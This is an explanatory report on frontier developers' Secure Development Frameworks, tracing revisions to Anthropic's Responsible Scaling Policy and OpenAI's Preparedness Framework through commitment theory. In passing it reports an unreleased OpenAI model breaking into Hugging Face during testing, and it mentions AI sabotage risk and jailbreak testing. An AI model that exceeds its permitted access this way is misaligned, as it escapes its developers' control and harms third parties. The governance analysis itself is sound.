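# External accountability for AI developers' Secure Development Frameworks

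## What a Secure Development Framework is and what its archive records

A Secure Development Framework (SDF) is a document in which a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, sets out how it will test its models for catastrophic risks and what safeguards it will put in place against them. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, or acting on its own against its developer's intentions. The company that writes the rules usually also decides whether a model has met them, and it can usually change them. Safeguards take money and time, and the burden tends to be greatest when a model is nearly ready and rivals are close. A company may then have both its strongest reason to loosen its rules and the power to do so.

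Companies were publishing these documents before the name "Secure Development Framework" came into use. The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, credits Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with publishing the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework and Meta its Frontier AI Framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that published one following the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. In late 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed six companies, including Mistral AI, that had signed a commitment at the time to publish one but had not yet done so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes plans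 for periodic updating among the features that the documents share.

### One threshold and the safeguard it triggers

Most SDFs center on an if-then rule. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI must then have security controls that meet its High standard, and it must have safeguards against misuse that meet the same standard before it releases the model outside the company.

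OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed the line. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed the line or asks for deeper testing, such as trials by human experts. If the model has crossed the line, staff write a Safeguards Report, which matches each plausible route to harm with a safeguard and estimates the remaining risk. The group then recommends for or against release, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision.

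Everyone with a say in that chain works for OpenAI or sits on its board. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants it. Applying the rule also requires judgement, because the help must be "meaningful", the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the test scores inform the decision but do not settle it. There are decent reasons for relying on judgement, since no test cleanly separates a dangerous model from a safe one. But an outsider with the full text still could not tell whether OpenAI had followed it.

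Above High sits "Critical", where the response is far more drastic. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. It confirmed the designation on September 1 in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the first time it had placed a model at that level. Between the preliminary finding and the confirmation, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that it had also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. (In the breach, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform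 for sharing AI models, during testing.)

OpenAI slowed down and reopened the rules in the same weeks. It had written in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Rules drafted before anyone had seen such a model probably did need work. But a company would also want softer rules at that point, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

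### Rules, results and reasons

Developers publish two other kinds of document that readers easily mistake for an SDF. A system card accompanies a model's release and summarises the tests on the model and its safeguards. Anthropic introduced the other kind, the Risk Report, in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes one every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report covers all of its publicly deployed models, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than models in earlier reports. Anthropic must give its view of the overall risk and explain whether, and why, the benefits justify it.

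The SDF sets out the rules, the system card reports the results for one model, and the Risk Report gives the company's argument for carrying on. A company could publish excellent system cards under an SDF that no longer required it to act on the results. Risk Reports partly address this problem because the company has to defend its decision in public. But Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. GovAI also points out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

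### Anthropic's July 2025 proposal

The name "Secure Development Framework" comes from Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (July 2025), a two-page outline for federal, state or international legislation. It was meant to apply only to the largest developers. In the accompanying post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic suggested possible cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

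A covered company would have to write an SDF before deployment and follow it. The SDF would have to:

- name the models it applies to, and describe how the company plans to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks from them;
- address the process for modifying the SDF;
- identify a corporate officer with primary responsibility for compliance;
- describe how employees can raise concerns, and their protections from retaliation;
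- require the company to confirm separately, before each frontier deployment, that it has implemented the SDF.

The company would also keep copies of the SDF and its updates for at least five years. It would post the current SDF on its website, publish a system card with each new model, and certify its own compliance. It could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would endanger the public or the model's security, but would have to briefly identify and justify the redactions.

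The outline has three lines on enforcement. The law would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, though the outline gives no amounts. The company would have a 30-day right to cure, which in other statutes generally lets a company avoid the penalty by fixing the violation in that time. Anthropic supports the ban on false statements, arguing that once lying about compliance is plainly illegal, existing whistleblower protections cover an employee who reports it.

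The outline sets no minimum level of strictness and no limit on what a company may change in its SDF. The company has to describe its process for making changes, but leaving the decision to the chief executive would seem to qualify. Anthropic left this open on purpose, arguing that rigid government standards would backfire because evaluation methods go out of date within months. That is a serious argument for keeping test methods flexible, but a weaker one for letting a company drop a promise to stop.

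### What an archive can and cannot do

The five-year retention rule is the beginning of a framework archive, a record of past SDF versions and the reasons given for changing them. The rule is modest because developers have to publish only the SDF currently in use. A company could keep the old versions in its own files, where an investigator might obtain them but the public could not.

Anthropic's own practice goes further. In late May 2026, its RSP page listed eight versions with their dates, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.3, along with notes on the changes (Anthropic, 2026). An entry from October 2024 shows why such a record is useful. Anthropic disclosed there that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. The breach was trivial and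 the reason may well be sound. But with the old text available, a reader can see that Anthropic missed a deadline and then doubled it, which the new text alone would not show.

Anyone can also compare versions to see larger changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the 2026 text, the company declines to bind itself unilaterally to its recommendations for the industry.

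The record still has gaps. The page offers marked-up comparisons for four of the eight versions, but not for version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite. Readers have to compare two long documents themselves or rely on the company's account of what changed, although a markup of a full rewrite might be unreadable. The archive is also voluntary. In its current policy, Anthropic commits to keeping the latest version online and logging the differences from the previous one, but not to keeping the full texts of older versions online.

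An archive can prove that a rule changed, and when, but it cannot stop the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees who hold no shares in the company and help choose its board. The company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic staff member on the day version 3.0 came out, acknowledges that the company "has always had the ability to revise the RSP", although it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably. An archive also preserves what the company promised and the reasons it chose to give, but it cannot show whether the safeguards were actually running.

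### Lasting disclosure and lasting substance

In July 2025, Anthropic argued that a legal requirement would ensure that disclosures, then voluntary, "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful". In December, it wrote in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that the California law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly".

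The July sentence is about disclosures, the December one is about commitments, and the word "quietly" is important. A law can make disclosure last by requiring a company to always have an SDF on its website and tell the truth about it. The substance lasts only if next year's SDF demands at least as much as this year's, which such a law need not require. Weaker commitments are also easier to certify honestly. Suppose a company replaces "we will stop training until these safeguards are ready" with "we will consider stopping". If it publishes the new text, keeps a copy of the old one and truthfully certifies that it is in compliance, it has done nothing wrong under the July 2025 outline.

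Disclosure may still deter a company from weakening its rules, because doing so openly could lose it customers, staff or support from legislators. There is also a case against preventing changes to the substance of the rules. GovAI would on balance rather have a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow in practice. The protection publicity gives depends on whether anyone with influence over the company reads the new text and objects.

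The companies have also separated their legal compliance documents from their voluntary policies, which makes the gap more visible. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and other regulations, and describes the RSP as its voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) did much the same in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. If a promise appears only in the voluntary document, a disclosure law may support it less than the July 2025 claim suggests.

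By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for more than disclosure. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its Advanced AI Framework that transparency alone "is not sufficient" and that self-assessment "is not enough". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay quoted by Quartz (2026) that the time had come for "more serious and binding regulation". The new proposal adds independent evaluators who publish reviews of a developer's risk reports, penalties that scale with global revenue, and options for letting a government agency block dangerous models. It drops the 30-day right to cure and, surprisingly, the five-year retention rule. A developer still only has to describe its process for changing its SDF, so it remains free to rewrite it, and the proposal relies on outsiders to judge the risk directly.

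Outside checks on a developer come in four main kinds. In an audit, independent evaluators examine whether the developer followed its SDF (a compliance review), or whether its safeguards work and the remaining risk is acceptable (a substantive audit). Regulation backs the framework with a legal duty and lets a public authority punish breaches. In litigation, plaintiffs ask a court to hold the company to what it told the public, its users or its investors. Board structure gives people with no financial stake in a release some power over the directors and executives who decide on it.

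## The theory of why a developer may rewrite its own rules

All four kinds of check respond to a problem economists call time inconsistency. A promise can be the best one to make today and still not be worth keeping when the time comes, even if the person who made it was sincere and still wants the same things.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government doesn't want houses built there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams or levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are up, the government's best choice will be to protect them, because refusing can no longer stop anyone from building them. So they build, and the army's engineers put up the levees.

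The general version has two periods. In the second, the government chooses the policy with the best results, taking what people did in the first period as given. A government planning in advance would also consider how people's expectations of the second-period policy affect what they do in the first. The two choices match only if those expectations don't change behaviour, or if the change doesn't affect the outcome. Kydland and Prescott stressed that their case against discretion does not assume policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that, surprisingly, the problem arises even in a society of identical households without a greedy ruler.

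Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, is closer to an AI company's position. The prospect of a patent encourages people to invent, but once the invention exists, society would do better to let everyone copy it. An SDF also brings many of its benefits early. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), charged that Anthropic and its staff had used the RSP's commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment, but said its purpose was to make regulation more likely. Whatever their size, a company has already received benefits like these by the time a model nears a threshold, and from then on the promise is mostly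 a burden.

### Ways to bind oneself

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) had already described a remedy, a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can believe his refusal.

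The seller can still pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, so the bet binds the buyer only if the third party refuses. A buyer can also stake his reputation, but Schelling pointed out that this works only if people know both what he promised and what he then did. A company posts the promises in its SDF on its website, but outsiders often can't see what it then does.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, applied similar reasoning to rulers who borrow. The Stuart kings of England forced their subjects to lend them money and repaid it unpredictably. In 1604–5 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements. Government borrowing then grew more than tenfold in nine years. The Crown wanted so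 much money because of war, but that doesn't explain why lenders had become willing to lend it.

North and Weingast accept that a king's reputation for repaying his debts often works, but say it tends to fail when his survival is in doubt. A king who may lose a war this year cares little about the terms lenders will offer him in ten years. They saw institutions as a complement to reputation, needed most at those moments. An AI company that expects to become irrelevant if it falls a year behind is in a similar position.

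A veto does not guarantee credibility, however. *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) argues that whether extra veto points help depends on the structure of partisan interests. Parliament represented people with wealth to lose. By the same reasoning, a body with a veto over changes to an SDF protects the framework only if its members care whether the rules get weaker.

### When publicity is enough

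A simple inequality brings these pieces together. A developer revises a rule when

**B > pR + L**

Here B is what the developer gains by proceeding, and p is the chance that outsiders notice the change and understand it. R is the reputational cost if they do, including lost customers, staff and political goodwill. L is the expected legal or organisational cost of making the change. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

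| B | R | p | L | Cost of revising (pR + L) | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | Revises |
| 4 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 4.5 | Keeps the rule |
| 8 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.0 | Revises |
| 8 | 5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 | Keeps the rule |

When B is 4, the tipping point is p = 0.8. Better disclosure can move p past that point, and it takes little effort. The developer can keep old versions online, mark up changes, and write its rules in plain language. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules so that a deviation would be obvious.

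When B is 8, publicity alone won't stop the developer from rewriting the rule, because the reputational cost is only 5 even if everyone notices. The developer keeps the rule only if L exceeds 3. Kydland and Prescott also suggested making rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass economic policy rules that took effect only after two years.

B and R also change over time. Most of the costs in R arrive later, so a company that fears for its survival will give them less weight. If it counts them at 60 percent of their full value, R falls from 5 to 3, and the company revises even when B is 4 and p is 1. A close race would tend to raise B at the same time.

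R depends on how people react to a revision, which is in dispute. Mowshowitz describes public anger as the mechanism that enforced Anthropic's RSP. Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards aren't ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asks people to judge a revision on its merits, without a presumption against loosening the rules. This approach would be better if outsiders could reliably tell good revisions from bad ones, but if they can't, it lowers R for both.

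### Two developers and a lone pause

A developer's gain from proceeding depends on what its rivals do. In the table below, developers X and Y each choose whether to pause, and the first number in each cell is X's payoff.

| | Y pauses | Y proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **X pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **X proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

X gets 1 more by proceeding than by pausing, whatever Y does, and the same is true for Y. So both proceed and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A rule that bound both companies would leave both better off, so in principle they should both support one.

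GovAI identifies this kind of collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification for version 3.0 and considers the problem real. Karnofsky, however, does not think the prisoner's dilemma fits today's industry. He believes some companies close behind the frontier would see a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". Such a company can be represented by lowering Y's payoff for a joint pause from 3 to 0.5. Y would then rather race than have both stop, so X has no bargain to offer, and a government would have to impose the pause against Y's wishes. This strengthens the case for legislation.

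Karnofsky argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe. Less careful developers would carry on and might take the lead. The pause might also persuade no one, because of what he calls the "grey zone", a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are low-risk but cannot show that they are high-risk. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in these conditions would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He doesn't rule out a lone pause in future, but he opposes promising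 one in advance.

*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* similarly argued that a global, lasting and enforced pause could reduce risk significantly, while a pause on large training runs in the West alone, with no pause on new computing hardware, would have more ambiguous effects.

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader objected that "cautious" is not a permanent trait of a company. A developer that matches a reckless rival's pace has stopped being cautious, so the world gains less from having it in the lead. Mowshowitz worries that a company could use "you should see one of the other guys" to excuse almost any risk. He also expects Anthropic's reasoning to leave other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

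I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter, replied that leading developers help to create political will by what they say about a pause, whereas Karnofsky treats the lack of it as a fact to plan around. GovAI thought that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation. Its June 2026 call for binding rules partly answers that criticism. GovAI also thinks a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have spurred action in a way that a Risk Report will not.

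OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 offers a little evidence against Karnofsky's argument, since the company was still able to announce a Critical-level model soon afterwards. But the Hugging Face breach had made the danger easy to explain, and the pause was far shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind. His argument is convincing for a company that would have to stop for years with rivals close behind, but much less so for a company with a clear lead that pauses briefly. He allows that a few developers far ahead of the rest might manage to slow down somewhat.

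### Costly triggers and quiet misjudgements

Karnofsky's other main claim is that a rule a company can't realistically meet can pressure it not to admit what its own models can do. Most people understood the old RSP to require protection against state-backed hackers at its higher thresholds. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in the time available without something like a pause, potentially for years. He writes that this seemed to create "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls.

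Under the inequality, a developer with B at 4, R at 5 and p at 0.9 won't openly change its rule. But it could bias its assessment of the model and report that the model is still below the threshold. If outsiders would catch this only 30 percent of the time, the expected cost is 1.5, which is less than the benefit of 4. Raising L for changes to the text wouldn't prevent this, and could make it worse by discouraging open changes, which are more honest. Someone outside the company would have to check the assessment.

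Karnofsky's answer is to lower the stakes by using Risk Reports, which describe the risk but don't trigger an automatic halt. His account of the pressure deserves weight, since he worked on these decisions and the admission is awkward for Anthropic. But a company could instead keep the halt and let someone with nothing to lose from it decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky says Anthropic has almost no experience with outside review and is still working out who could do it impartially. GovAI replies that committing to work with such reviewers would help create them.

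Lower stakes have drawbacks too. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Mowshowitz also doubts that public goals will push a company as hard as the prospect of having to stop. Karnofsky thinks the old RSP influenced Anthropic mostly because everyone there knew the leadership had publicly declared a goal, but he calls this an open question. His best example is Anthropic's work on making its models resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic did much of that work while the policy still carried the threat of a halt, so the example doesn't show whether the public goal or the threat mattered.

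### The case for rules that can change

A fixed rule is only as good as what its writers knew at the time. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, which put it in the grey zone. Longer laboratory trials have been little help, because more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company still bound to its 2023 tests would now learn very little from them.

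Rigid rules can also misdirect effort. Karnofsky says the RSP led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures against model theft, such as limits on how much data can leave its systems. He worries that it neglected duller security work as a result. Other requirements may be impossible to meet. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible". When staff think a rule is unreasonable, they may follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

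Even some harsh critics accept much of this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company to answer for having made the promise. In his view, a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky responds that "we can revise anytime" poorly describes a process that took a year of effort. In other words, L was above zero, but the friction was largely internal, and Karnofsky would like somewhat less of it next time.

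A rule can be open to change without the company being free to change it at will. Kydland and Prescott's delay had an exception for emergencies. Similarly, a developer could be allowed to replace an outdated test within weeks but required to wait, or get outside consent, before dropping a promise to stop.

### Learning or pressure

A company may revise a rule because it has learned something or because the rule has become burdensome, and it could publish the same explanation in either case. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 gives both kinds of reason, citing ambiguous thresholds, an anti-regulatory political climate, and requirements that were very hard to meet alone. Karnofsky gives the most weight to learning from design flaws. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more emphasis on competition, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are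 blazing ahead".

Of the stated reasons for the change, the ambiguity of the biology tests was a new discovery, but competition was a known problem. METR's first post on these policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023, already discussed what to do if other companies rushed forward. Finding that a test is unreliable is a good reason to replace it, but removing the rule's consequence takes a further argument. The LessWrong commenter aysja similarly said that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments entirely. Karnofsky does have a further argument, because the grey zone also bears on whether a pause would persuade anyone. So the removal isn't proof of pressure, though cost clearly had a lot to do with it.

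Timing is harder to interpret. A change made long before a rule starts to constrain the developer looks more like learning. Anthropic's staff were discussing something like version 3.0 of the policy by January 2025, more than a year before its release, and the old version had not yet forced the company to stop. But its leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years.

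A series of revisions would be better evidence than any single one of whether a company is learning or responding to pressure. A company that is learning should sometimes make its rules stricter, including in ways that cost it money. If every change saves money, pressure is the more likely explanation. An investigator with access to dated test results, drafts and board papers could also check what the company knew when it decided. Developers could make this easier by writing down in advance which findings would lead them to change a rule.

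## What successive versions of the frameworks show

Anthropic issued nine versions of its RSP between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework and announced a third. Readers can compare the versions to see whether either company has ever made its rules stricter to its own disadvantage. Such a change would suggest that the company was responding more to what it had learned than to pressure.

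Across successive versions of its framework, Anthropic has fairly steadily loosened what it must do when a model becomes dangerous, while adding to what it must publish and whom it must consult. OpenAI's revisions are more mixed. But both companies held back models or training in the second half of 2026, and Anthropic did so after deleting its promise to pause.

### Anthropic's rules before the rewrite

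The first RSP used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a degree of dangerous capability with the safeguards it required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level.

When Anthropic wrote version 2.0 in October 2024, it checked how well it had followed version 1.0 and disclosed four shortfalls. It had missed the testing deadline, and it had replaced some placeholder tests of model autonomy without updating the policy. It had also run some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and it hadn't designed one set of tests around the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. In three of the four cases, it changed the policy to fit what it had done or could do. A developer that had guessed at the details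 of a new kind of policy would probably have needed to make such changes, but a developer could also change a rule because that is easier than following it.

Version 2.1, in March 2025, was somewhat stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and committed to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards.

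Version 2.2 followed on May 14, 2025. Anthropic called it a minor revision, and it amended only a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was meant to stop. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it first had to meet it, when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. The new footnote may have been a more honest account of what Anthropic could defend against, since perhaps no company its size could have stopped a skilled employee determined to steal a model.

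### What version 3.0 changed

The table below compares versions 2.2 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, drawing on GovAI's analysis of the two.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels" | No such promise |
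| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI research threshold | A model that could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| What crossing it requires | An "affirmative case" that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Work towards the relevant goals in a public roadmap |
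| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts high and may come down | Anthropic starts lower and goes up if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |

GovAI points out that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally. In April 2026, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company can do that without a policy, so the addition clarifies Anthropic's position but doesn't bind it.

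The security change concerns model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The old RSP's "ASL-4 security standard" called for RAND's Security Level 4, which would protect the weights against state-level attackers. That level now appears only among the industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it will "strive to advance".

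The AI research threshold matters because a model that speeds up AI development could lead to more dangerous successors before anyone knows how to control them. The old policy had two such thresholds. Anthropic removed the lower one and redefined the upper one using its existing measure of dramatic acceleration, so a model can now do a junior researcher's whole job without crossing the AI research threshold.

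Anthropic's models were close to the lower threshold when the company removed it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. In the meantime, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work. It had promised to do this for all its strongest models without waiting for them to cross the threshold. If Anthropic had only wanted to avoid the work of making an affirmative case, it would have had little reason to volunteer a related document.

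The last row of the table describes a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer change its safeguards in response to what rivals do. In version 1.0, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

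In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky defends version 3.0 partly by saying that the RSP always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. That fairly describes version 2.0, but version 1.0 described something close to a wartime exception. People who joined or praised Anthropic in 2023 because of the RSP had therefore read a considerably firmer promise than the one Karnofsky describes.

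### What Anthropic kept and added

Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard when it moved to version 3.0. It still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Those protections include access controls, security for the weights, and classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers).

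It also added a risk category, "high-stakes sabotage", for models that have extensive access to sensitive systems and could manipulate how their successors are trained or used. Another new promise reverses the usual competitor clause. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. GovAI considers this valuable and encourages other developers to copy it. However, Anthropic could use the cost condition to avoid matching a rival, and the clause has no effect if Anthropic's safeguards are already the best in the industry.

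The largest additions were Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says that missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on it, but that the goals are not hard commitments. By April 2, 2026, it had completed two. It had launched "moonshot" security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects. It had also written an internal report on data retention. These goals were easy to meet because launching a project and writing a report are both within a company's control.

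In February 2026, Anthropic set a harder goal, which was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match everything found by the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on October 6, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. The target was specific enough that a failure would have been clear, and Anthropic preserved the original wording so that readers can check the result against it. But Anthropic chose the target itself and judged whether it had succeeded.

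Since February, most of the changes have been to oversight and definitions. Version 3.2 gave the LTBT a role in outside review of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and keeps the same basic structure, including an appendix on competitors. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the RSP had changed since the last report, including changes to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. This is useful because people reading about the risk also see how the rules have changed.

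### GovAI's verdict and the harsher ones

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, whose GovAI analysis gives their own views rather than the centre's, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more positively after studying it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pause commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when that was false. The third option, which they preferred, was to drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something else in return.

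They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argued that Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on what rivals did, such as minimum staffing for Roadmap goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level. These commitments would hold Anthropic back much less than a pause would, so competition doesn't explain why they are missing.

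GovAI also feared that other companies would cite Anthropic's decision as a reason to weaken their own rules without adding any transparency. Developers do borrow from one another. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI credits Anthropic's RSP as a parallel for its own Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, and Meta's framework as one source for its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Developers could likewise copy Anthropic's Risk Reports or its removal of pause commitments.

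Harsher critics, including Zvi Mowshowitz and Oliver Habryka, focus less on whether the new policy is sensible than on how Anthropic benefited from the old one. GovAI's preference for honesty doesn't fully answer their objection. If a company may drop a promise whenever keeping it becomes unrealistic, readers should trust its next promise less, however candidly it explains the change. GovAI accepts that some people have lost trust for this reason, and says Anthropic will have to earn it back by following the new policy.

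### A threshold met and a pause nobody required

The new AI research threshold had been in place for about nine months when Anthropic announced that it had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces this change through the company's filings for a public share offering. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on November 10, 2026, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

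This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that lower stakes make candour easier. Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic only to pursuing its Roadmap goals, and Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold before any single model had clearly done so. But companies can face legal liability for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, so Anthropic had a separate reason to be open.

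On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of its strongest new models. Dario Amodei said the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

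GovAI had thought Anthropic would probably never pause, so the decision to pause counts against the more cynical readings of version 3.0. The pause is narrower than the one Anthropic used to promise, which also covered training. It also came three weeks after a major release, when pausing is relatively easy because the next model is not yet due, and it rests on the leadership's judgement alone. Version 3.4 was still the latest listed when Anthropic updated its RSP page on December 2, so the company had not turned the pause into a new rule.

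### OpenAI's framework from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a beta, on December 18, 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The framework limited a model's development or deployment according to its level of risk and set up a Preparedness team alongside the Safety Advisory Group. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists.

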